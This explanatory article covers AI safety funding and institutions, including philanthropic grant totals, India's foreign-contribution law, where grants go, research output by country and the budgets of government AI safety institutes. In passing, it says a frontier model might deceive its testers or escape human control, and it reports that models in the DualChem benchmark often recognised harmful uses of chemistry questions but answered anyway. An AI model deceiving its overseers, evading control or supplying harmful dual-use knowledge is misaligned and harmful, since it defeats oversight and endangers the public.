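# Investment in AI Safety Infrastructure in India, the Global South and High-Income Countries

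## What AI safety infrastructure is and how spending on it is counted

AI safety infrastructure is the set of researchers, testing facilities, datasets, institutions and incident-reporting systems that find harm from artificial intelligence and help reduce it. If a chatbot is built to refuse requests for a bomb recipe, the refusal is a safety feature of the product, while the people who test whether it also refuses in Assamese, the questions they ask and the office that collects reports of its failures are infrastructure. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for this work, mostly in a few rich countries. Deployment, the use of AI systems by the public, firms or government, is spread much more widely. India, with 1.4 billion people, is the largest country that mainly uses AI built elsewhere.

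Some of the research is basic work, such as collecting test questions. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) studied how well chatbots answer the health questions that Indians actually ask. They interviewed five civil-society groups, four of which already ran chatbots. They then paid 15 data workers ₹10 for each question they wrote or adapted in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, and ₹20 for each answer they judged. The team also had language models grade the same answers. The models were very consistent but gave scores in a narrow range, while the human graders were more sensitive to wording, gaps and small factual differences. Automated grading can therefore supplement human grading at a lower cost, but cannot yet replace it.

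An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and evaluation capacity is the ability to run one. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to evaluate a maternal-health assistant that Indian women use on WhatsApp. Health experts wrote 150 patient profiles and marked each as an emergency, a case for same-day care or neither. The team turned each profile into a query in English, Hindi and Assamese, making 450 tests. The system should have sent the woman to care in 270 tests and did so in 239. It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. Assamese is a low-resource language, meaning that there is little digital text or speech in it for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. These counts are too small to rank the languages, but a team that tested only in English would have reported no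 missed immediate emergencies. The system did, however, mark five of the immediate emergencies in English as needing only same-day care.

Some institutions are set up to do such testing permanently. The best-known kind is the AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and develops the science of testing them, usually without power to regulate. Britain set up the first. The institutes often examine models before release, but Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

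Incident reporting is the least developed part of AI safety infrastructure. A California law of September 2025 requires developers of large models to disclose safety protocols and incident reports, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). India's government has endorsed a national incident database. It was not yet operational in February 2026, according to the economist Rajagopalan's *India's AI Wedding Buffet* (2026). India's binding rules on labelling deepfakes took effect that month.

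### Two meanings of "safety"

People who argue about safety spending often mean different things by "safety". In one sense, it concerns severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or it might deceive its testers or escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped shape, covers only "emerging risks" of this kind, some of which have already caused documented harm.

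The other sense covers everyday harm from systems already in use, such as error, bias, fraud and deepfakes. Orembo calls these deployment risks, as opposed to model risks, and includes cases such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers or a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested it in. A United Nations scientific panel found cases in which machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". *IndicSafe* (2026), a test set for South Asian languages, mostly covers this kind of harm. Its prompts include hate speech, religious provocation and a question about whether garlic can cure cancer.

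The narrower sense is older. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reports that for most of the 2010s a small group used the term for catastrophic and largely theoretical risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wider sense, in which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many safety researchers would say they agree, yet treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because it affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. Someone at a meeting of White House advisers told Semafor of an opposing worry, that a wide definition ties bioweapons to content moderation, so a partisan dispute over content moderation could derail work on bioweapons. That is a reason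 for political care, but not a reason to stop counting a missed obstetric emergency as a safety failure.

Published research on AI safety extends beyond the narrow sense of the term. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an engineering problem with little connection to extinction risk. The review covered mainly peer-reviewed work found by November 2023 and left out most of the preprints and online forums where people discuss frontier risks. It is therefore good evidence that the wide sense is well established, but not of how the field divides its effort today.

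The location of spending matters far more for deployment risks than for model risks. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something available to all, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen comes close to that if the testers share it, so one good laboratory in London could serve Nairobi as well. A finding that a chatbot handles emergencies properly in English does not carry over to Assamese, and somebody has to run the test again with Assamese speakers and Indian medical guidelines. When Jha and colleagues first used a language model to grade answers, it agreed with their experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked India-specific guidelines as mistakes. The line between model and deployment risks is not sharp, since a laboratory can test how well a model imitates voices,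 but people can also use that ability to commit bank fraud.

The definition of AI safety also determines which spending is counted. The US National Science Foundation supported the maternal-health work through a research institute on societal decision-making. That grant is absent from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders kept by the grant-making platform Manifund. The bulletin lists the foundation only for a programme on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder on the list, invites founders to propose new safety organisations but automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk, which would presumably exclude a team testing pregnancy advice in Hindi.

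On the narrow count, a few identifiable funders supply most of the grant money, and India barely appears. The wide count includes more Indian spending, under headings such as health, language technology and digital services, but it does not close the gap, because rich countries spend more under similar headings. By Stanford HAI's figures, US federal agencies awarded about $5 billion in AI-related grants in 2024 alone, and some unknown part of that went to work that reduces harm. A spending total is of little use unless it comes with the definition of "safety" used to calculate it.

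The international AI summits show the same shift in meaning. At Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration about frontier risks. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 mentions of AI safety in it. The Seoul declaration of May 2024, which called for a network of safety institutes, has 14. The Paris statement of February 2025 has six and emphasises sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, in February 2026, was the first of the series in the global south. Its declaration refers to secure and trusted AI but never uses the word "safety". It was endorsed by 92 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.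 Rajagopalan thought the summit's real centrepiece was commercial. Word counts are a crude measure, however, as one of the seven working groups at New Delhi was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and companies made voluntary commitments that included better testing in under-represented languages. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### The global south, and China apart

The global south means the lower-income and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The name is geographically inaccurate, since India lies wholly north of the equator and Australia is excluded. Some writers reject it. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) prefer "Global Majority", which refers to where most people live. A more serious objection is that the label groups countries with little in common. Orembo stresses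 how much Africa's 54 countries alone differ in institutions and digital infrastructure, and doubts that each could run its own testing body. India can pay for a national AI programme and presents itself as the south's voice in AI diplomacy, but its budget does not indicate what Malawi can afford. The term is still used because it roughly describes the countries that use AI systems built and tested elsewhere.

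China does not fit that description. Its companies build models near the frontier, and by Stanford HAI's count it had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and two in South Asia. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of safety tests from China's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a risk-management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. Including China in a total for the global south would raise the total without showing what is spent in India or Kenya. However, it is not always possible to separate China's share. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder, supports safety capacity in "Asia, including China", but its website gives no totals from which China's share could be subtracted.

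### Counting the money

Funding totals depend on whether they count money announced, approved or paid out. According to a September 2026 press report cited by Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. All three figures are accurate, though the largest is about four times the smallest, and none measures AI safety spending alone because they also cover areas such as medical research. Some commitments are also dropped. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but that promise no longer appears on its website.

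Government figures for spending also differ in what they count. Indian budget papers distinguish the outlay (the total approved for a programme), the budget estimate (the sum planned for a year), the revised estimate (that sum as corrected during the year) and the actual (the only one that counts money spent). Stanford HAI reports European and American public spending on AI separately because many European contracts give only a maximum value, while American records show sums legally committed.

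Grants that pass from one funder to another can be counted twice. Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, totalling $9.15 million by November 2026. Adding the two funders' giving together may therefore count some of the same dollars twice. Manifund does not expect the overlap to change its overall picture much, which is probably right given that one funder plans to allocate $1 billion in 2026. But in a country whose whole safety field depends on a few small grants, one regrant could double the apparent total. To avoid double counting, analysts can count money at its source to learn who pays, or at the last recipient to learn where it is spent.

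Multi-year totals need to be divided by the number of years they cover. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Nvidia, the chip maker, has committed $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, or $50 million a year. The gift is compute, the specialised hardware and processing time needed to train, run and test AI models, so its dollar value depends on the price assigned to an hour of processing.

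Exchange rates can change a dollar total even when spending in rupees stays the same. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme, has an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million). At about ₹83 to the dollar, close to the rate when the government approved it in March 2024, that is $1.25 billion. At the ₹93 implied by a conversion in Singh and colleagues, it is $1.12 billion. Market rates are also a poor measure of what money buys. The ₹20 that a data worker earned for judging one chatbot answer is about 22 US cents, so a modest dollar grant pays for many such judgements in India, but imported chips are not similarly cheap.

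Company spending is the largest gap in the published totals. AI developers employ safety researchers and test their own models but seldom publish what this costs, and Manifund's list covers only grant-makers, so the totals are minimums. This omission probably makes safety spending look more evenly spread across countries than it is, because the leading developers outside China have their headquarters and most of their research staff in the United States and Britain. A little of the uncounted spending is in India. Four of the eight researchers behind the Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam health tests gave Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru as their employer, and their salaries appear on no list of safety grants.

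## Philanthropic and company money for safety research, and where it goes

The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the bulletin's rows as of 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. The totals exclude AI programmes funded by aid agencies. They also exclude government research grants, which overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

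| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | its own forecast | no, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | target on a hiring page, since removed | no |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | upper limit for all its causes | no |
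| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | job advertisement | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | grants recommended in its main round | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | its own forecast for one round | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | private communication | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate | no |
| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | $11m | ten months' grants, scaled up | yes |
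| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | multi-year pledge, divided by years | yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | ten months' grants, scaled up | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1m | $4m | its predecessor's remaining money | yes |

Much of the 2026 column consists of forecasts or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of the grants by November. Longview advises wealthy donors and mostly directs their money rather than its own. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is firmer because its evaluators have already recommended the grants.

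Even Coefficient Giving's 2025 total depends on what is counted. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building (training, events and other ways of bringing people in), up from $168 million in 2024. It also reports commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

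The table double-counts little money, but several donors appear in it more than once. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the other $34 million. Both also contribute to Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can therefore find other evaluators fairly easily, but the money will often still come from Moskovitz or Tallinn. Coefficient is trying to attract more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

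### How a grant is made

Most funders look for recipients themselves. The six in the table that take general applications account for only about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not answer most of those it gets, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for safety money. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research. It also runs open calls, but it has said that it hopes to draw the founders of new safety organisations especially from the staff of frontier AI companies, few of whom work in Lucknow or Lagos. The grant-makers are also mostly based elsewhere, and all 15 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were in San Francisco.

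Most groups outside the United States and Britain probably drop out at this stage, before anyone has assessed them. This is hard to prove because funders do not publish their applications by country. Some calls are exceptions. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes one on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, which accepted individuals, universities and nonprofits from anywhere in the world. Its grants ranged from under $100,000 to over $1 million.

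Assessment can be quick for people Coefficient already trusts. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more formal process. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the 2025 round. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn made the final adjustments. Before evaluators consider an application, the applicant normally has to win a smaller "speculation grant" from one of about 40 people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser. Over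 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.

Three of the 12 evaluators ran a "Fairness Track". The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists "empowering the global majority" in the uses, risks and benefits of AI among the track's aims for 2026. In 2025 these evaluators recommended $1.8 million, less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had planned. The evaluators on the parallel "Freedom Track", which had the same planned budget, recommended $14 million. The largest Fairness recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank. Kenya's ILINA Program, which trains and supports African researchers, got $79,000 from the track and more from other evaluators. In 2026 the Fairness Track's recommendations rose to $8 million, out of $63 million.

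An approved applicant also needs a legal entity that can receive the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support charities in any country that the United States does not regard as an adversary. It readily supports companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and may attach stricter conditions elsewhere. An individual needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. American tax law explains some of this caution. A US charity can endanger its tax exemption if it sends money abroad without records of its charitable use, according to a source quoted in Manifold Markets' *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*. The easiest solution is an American sponsor, and ILINA received its grant through one in California, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

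The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays most speculation grants within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. About 28% of the money it recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. This condition is harder to meet in a country where few people donate to AI safety. Smaller funders can be much faster. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average.

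### India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act

An Indian group approved by a foreign funder must also comply with the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), which governs how individuals, associations and companies in India may receive money from abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs administers the act.

Suppose three researchers in Pune began testing chatbots in Marathi in 2025, and an American charity now offers their association $30,000. The association cannot yet register under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which requires at least three years of operation, according to the Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026), a government explainer. It can instead apply for "prior permission", which covers a single specified source, purpose, amount and period, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), an analysis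 by an independent institute in New Delhi. A second foreign donor would require a second application.

Foreign grants must arrive in a designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. The researchers' association may spend at most 20% of the money on administration, down from 50% before 2020, and may not pass any of it to another association. The ban on transfers, also from 2020, prevents an Indian version of BlueDot's model, in which one established charity would take a large foreign grant and divide it among small new groups. A registered association must file an audited annual return naming its donors and renew its registration every five years.

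Under rules that took effect on 22 June 2026, an organisation must choose its activities from a list of 105 permitted purposes and name the states where it works. The government says scientific research is eligible for foreign money. But an association registered to work in Assam would need fresh approval before testing health advice with Kannada speakers in Karnataka. Organisations with foreign nationals in key positions cannot register, unless the foreigners are of Indian origin or the government makes an exception. This affects any group that wants an experienced safety researcher from abroad on its board.

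To renew its registration, an organisation must also show that it used at least ₹10 lakh (₹1 million, or about $10,800) of foreign money over the previous two years. Conventus Law's *Scope, Territory and Disclosure* (2026) warns that this leaves smaller organisations vulnerable. BlueDot's rapid grants average about $3,000, so a group funded only by these grants would need four in two years to qualify. Money sent through an American sponsor still falls under the Act because it becomes a foreign contribution when it reaches India, and the new rules require the recipient to identify the ultimate donor.

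The government maintains that the Act requires disclosure and bans nothing legitimate. The Press Information Bureau points out that about 16,200 associations received ₹22,963 crore (roughly $2.5 billion) in 2024–25, and compares the Act with foreign-influence laws in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The volume of money is good evidence that established charities can comply. The comparison is weaker because, by the Bureau's description, those four laws cover people who act for a foreign principal, mostly to influence politics, while the Indian law also covers a grant for a hospital or a laboratory.

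Registration is also easy to lose. On 15 July 2026 there were 14,449 active certificates, 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief* (2026). Many of the cancellations followed missed returns or similar lapses, not misconduct. When a registration ends, whatever the organisation bought with foreign money passes to a state authority, and this could include a testing group's computers. A bill now before a joint parliamentary committee would set up a central procedure for taking over such assets and returning them if the organisation regained its registration in time.

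### Which countries receive the grants

No published breakdown of AI safety grants by country exists, so any estimate has to start from individual grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round suits this best because the announcement names the charity that received each of its 88 grants. Judging by the charities' names, legal forms and known bases, about $30.9 million of the $34.3 million, or 90%, went to charities in the United States. Most of the rest went to Europe, including about $950,000 to Czech charities. No recipient is recognisably Indian. The only recipient clearly based in the global south is ILINA, which received a total of $369,000, about 1% of the money.

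Some charities receive money in one country for work done in another. Three British groups (the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab) received $2 million through American charities. Counting their money under Britain and ILINA's under Kenya lowers the American share to about 83%. Some American recipients presumably also pay people in other countries, but the list doesn't include those payments. Less than 1% of the money went to charities whose country is unclear.

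The count is also limited because this round was only about 6% of what the 13 funders gave in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the round at 86%. Other funders' giving is harder to count. Longview sends the reports of its private funds only to donors, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of safety grants, fills such gaps with rough estimates of a funder's total, but nobody can break these estimates down by country.

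Public information about Coefficient, by far the largest funder, suggests a similar pattern. Early in 2025, under its old name, it gave $5.4 million to an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford and $3 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The Oxford grant alone is almost 15 times what ILINA received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient's growth in 2026 has come partly from much larger grants to organisations it already supported. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory in California, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. If most new money goes to existing grantees, it will mostly be spent where they are based, and the Global South's share could fall even while total funding triples.

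Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia are absent from the 2025 round along with India, even though India's FCRA does not apply to them. One round is a small sample, but it suggests that the FCRA is an extra obstacle for Indian groups and that a shortage of contacts and applicants matters more.

Indian institutions receive foreign money for work close to AI safety in the wider sense. In August 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $900,000 over four years for the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University, Delhi. Ford Foundation's *National Law University, Delhi* (2025) gives the purpose as research and training towards "a safer, more equitable global digital ecosystem", which is broader than AI. The centre has also published a report, *Operationalising AI Safety*, which draws on experience from the global south. Ford's record does not show how much of the $225,000 a year goes to AI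 safety.

Another grant went to a technical institute in the same city. The Gates Foundation's *Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi* (2025) records $277,352 over 23 months to find uses of AI in healthcare for underserved people and show them at the New Delhi summit. That money promotes deployment, so it should not count as safety spending unless some of it pays for testing, which the stated purpose does not mention. Both recipients are established institutions, which puts them in a very different position from a young group of chatbot testers.

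### Company money

Companies' grants to outside researchers are small compared with the philanthropic totals. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million, roughly what Coefficient committed on an average day in August 2026. The fund last announced grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, but only applicants in the United States or Britain are eligible.

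Companies probably spend much more on their own safety teams than philanthropies spend on safety research, but there are no comparable figures for company spending. The cost would be hard to isolate even if companies tried, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also improving a product, and the same processors may run both safety tests and commercial jobs.

Publication counts give a rough idea of which companies do safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted safety articles from 2019 to 2024 that had at least one author at a given company. Its *AI safety* lists six American companies, three Chinese and one German (Bosch) among the ten most prolific. Microsoft had 326 articles, IBM 241 and Tencent 162. No Indian company is in the top ten, although India has some of the world's largest software firms. The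 count excludes unpublished research, and it assigns each company to one country, so it credits the work of Microsoft's researchers in Bengaluru to the United States.

### Research output and researchers

India does much better in research than in grants. By the Observatory's count, Indian institutions contributed to 2,327 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, about 4% of the world total.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
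|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 | 264 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 | 209 |

That put India fifth, close behind Britain and well ahead of Canada. Its annual output also grew almost sixteenfold over the period, the fastest growth in the top ten. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

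Other researchers cite the Indian articles much less often. About 4% of them are in the highly cited group, compared with 14% of American and 13% of British articles. Part of the difference arises because India's output has grown so quickly that most of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because Chinese output also grew fast, by 365%, and Chinese articles average 35.5 citations.

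India's 4% share of the world's safety research can't be compared directly with its apparent lack of funding, because the two figures mostly rest on different definitions of safety. The Observatory uses the wide definition, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports, while most of the funders in Manifund's bulletin use the narrow one. Many of the Indian articles may therefore deal with subjects that Coefficient would not fund anywhere. The Observatory also covers only English articles, and counts an article once for each contributing country. The figures do show that India has a sizeable body of researchers who already publish on related problems, so a funder wanting to support safety work there would not have to start from nothing.

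It is much less clear how many of these researchers leave, because the Observatory assigns each article to the country of the author's employer. A researcher from Hyderabad who joins a laboratory in California adds to the American total from then on, so the figures probably understate how much safety research Indians do. Several funders give people a reason to move. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, is building a campus there for more than 200 people, and pays the expenses of founders who attend its five-day incubator there. The Foresight Institute, another Californian funder, strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has added a smaller community site in Cape Town.

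## Government AI safety institutes and their budgets

Britain planned to give its AI Security Institute £66 million (about $89 million) in 2025–26. Among the private funders with a known total for 2025, only Coefficient Giving gave more to AI safety. The United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, gives its counterpart about $10 million a year. These figures are hard to compare because the institutes do different jobs under different laws.

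### From access to publication

A safety institute can buy access to a released chatbot, but to find dangerous abilities before release, it needs the developer to give it access to the model. Preferably this would be a version without the usual refusals, which can hide a model's ability to answer questions about subjects such as nerve agents. In Britain and the United States, this access depends on the developer's consent. Under President Biden, leading American companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal agreements with that division in August 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements and recently announced a new research memorandum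 with Google DeepMind.

Access to a developer's model costs an institute little, though arranging it takes lawyers, some senior staff and a good deal of trust. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers connect to it, so the institute has no copy to protect. However, the institute needs vetted staff and secure networks to protect its findings, because criminals could use a reliable way around a model's safeguards. The institutes' budgets do not show what these protections cost.

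Designing the tests takes longer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the American centre's first test with the data company Scale AI. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then assembled 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

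Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. The researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

The partners have not published what DualChem cost. Their contract was a cooperative research agreement. American law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities under such an agreement but not pay the company, so Scale presumably bore much of the expense. If each of the 600 questions took three hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the set would have cost $180,000. Hamna and colleagues paid ₹10 a question for writing health questions in Indian languages, and at that rate 600 questions would cost about $65. Neither figure includes the researchers'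 salaries.

Running the tests can also be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so a new testing body does not have to build its own. Tests that need human participants cost more. For a study of AI persuasion published in *Science*, the British institute's researchers and their colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people.

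Staff are probably the largest identifiable expense. A hundred technical specialists at £150,000 a year each, including pension and taxes, would cost £15 million, a little under a quarter of the British institute's 2025–26 budget. The rest would have to cover other staff, grants, contractors and computing time. The institute also gets some computing time from the national AI Research Resource, a pool of public supercomputers. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has committed a separate £1 billion to expanding that pool. Britain therefore spends more on the institute than its budget shows.

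Testers normally report their findings to the developer, who can still change the model, and to their own government. Britain's AI Security Institute also informs allied governments. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Two former officials told the Associated Press that US officials recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

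The institutes differ most in their publication practices. Britain's institute published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on the abilities of advanced systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set standards.

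Keeping some test material private makes sense because models can learn a widely available test. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need tests that no model has seen. But an institute in Dhaka cannot check or reuse a hidden test. Publishing the method and a small sample of questions would help the institute without letting models learn the rest, at least where the questions are not dangerous.

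### Budgets, staff and powers

The table below converts pounds to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. The other conversions are approximate. All sums are planned, approved or offered funding, not actual spending.

| Body | US dollars | Year and basis | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
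| Britain: AI Security Institute | $89m | 2025–26, planned | no figure | none |
| United States: CAISSI | $10m–$11m | fiscal 2026, approved | no figure | none |
| European Union: AI Office | about $10m in all | 2025 tender for outside safety testing | over 125 in the whole office | can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | about $7m | 2024 commitment, divided by its five years | no figure | none |
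| Japan: AI Safety Institute | no figure | – | about 30 in 2025 | none |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | no figure | – | about 30 planned at launch | none itself, but a ministry can impose fines |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | about $39m in all | 2022 grant to its host centre | no figure | none |
| China: several bodies | no figure | – | no figure | regulator requires tests before public release |

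DSIT (2025) allots Britain's institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, slightly less than in 2025–26. In a note to the plan, DSIT describes this as enough "to maintain current operations". It warns that its figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ. The sum is small by the department's standards, as more than twice as much goes to the National Measurement System, whose work includes keeping weights and clocks accurate.

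In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period over which it will be spent. The money would raise the annual budget to £100 million (about $134 million) if spread evenly over three years from April 2027, or triple the budget for one year if spent all at once. The difference matters because the institute mainly needs permanent staff.

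The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sources give three different figures for its budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, puts it at $10 million out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) uses $11 million as the base for the next year's request. IFP, an American think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. The $15 million figure may include money or staff from elsewhere in NIST, which would be easy to miss in an appropriation. Even at $15 million, the centre's budget is less than a fifth of the British institute's.

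Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

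The administration has asked for $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. According to Gates and Szakal, the money would pay for tests of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese frontier models, and assessment of how fast AI is progressing. The same request would increase the centre's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The fiscal year began in October, but the $28 million was still only a request on 12 November, when the spending bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft.

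The American centre has problems with leadership as well as funding. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Without a permanent director, the centre might not do three times as much testing even if its budget tripled.

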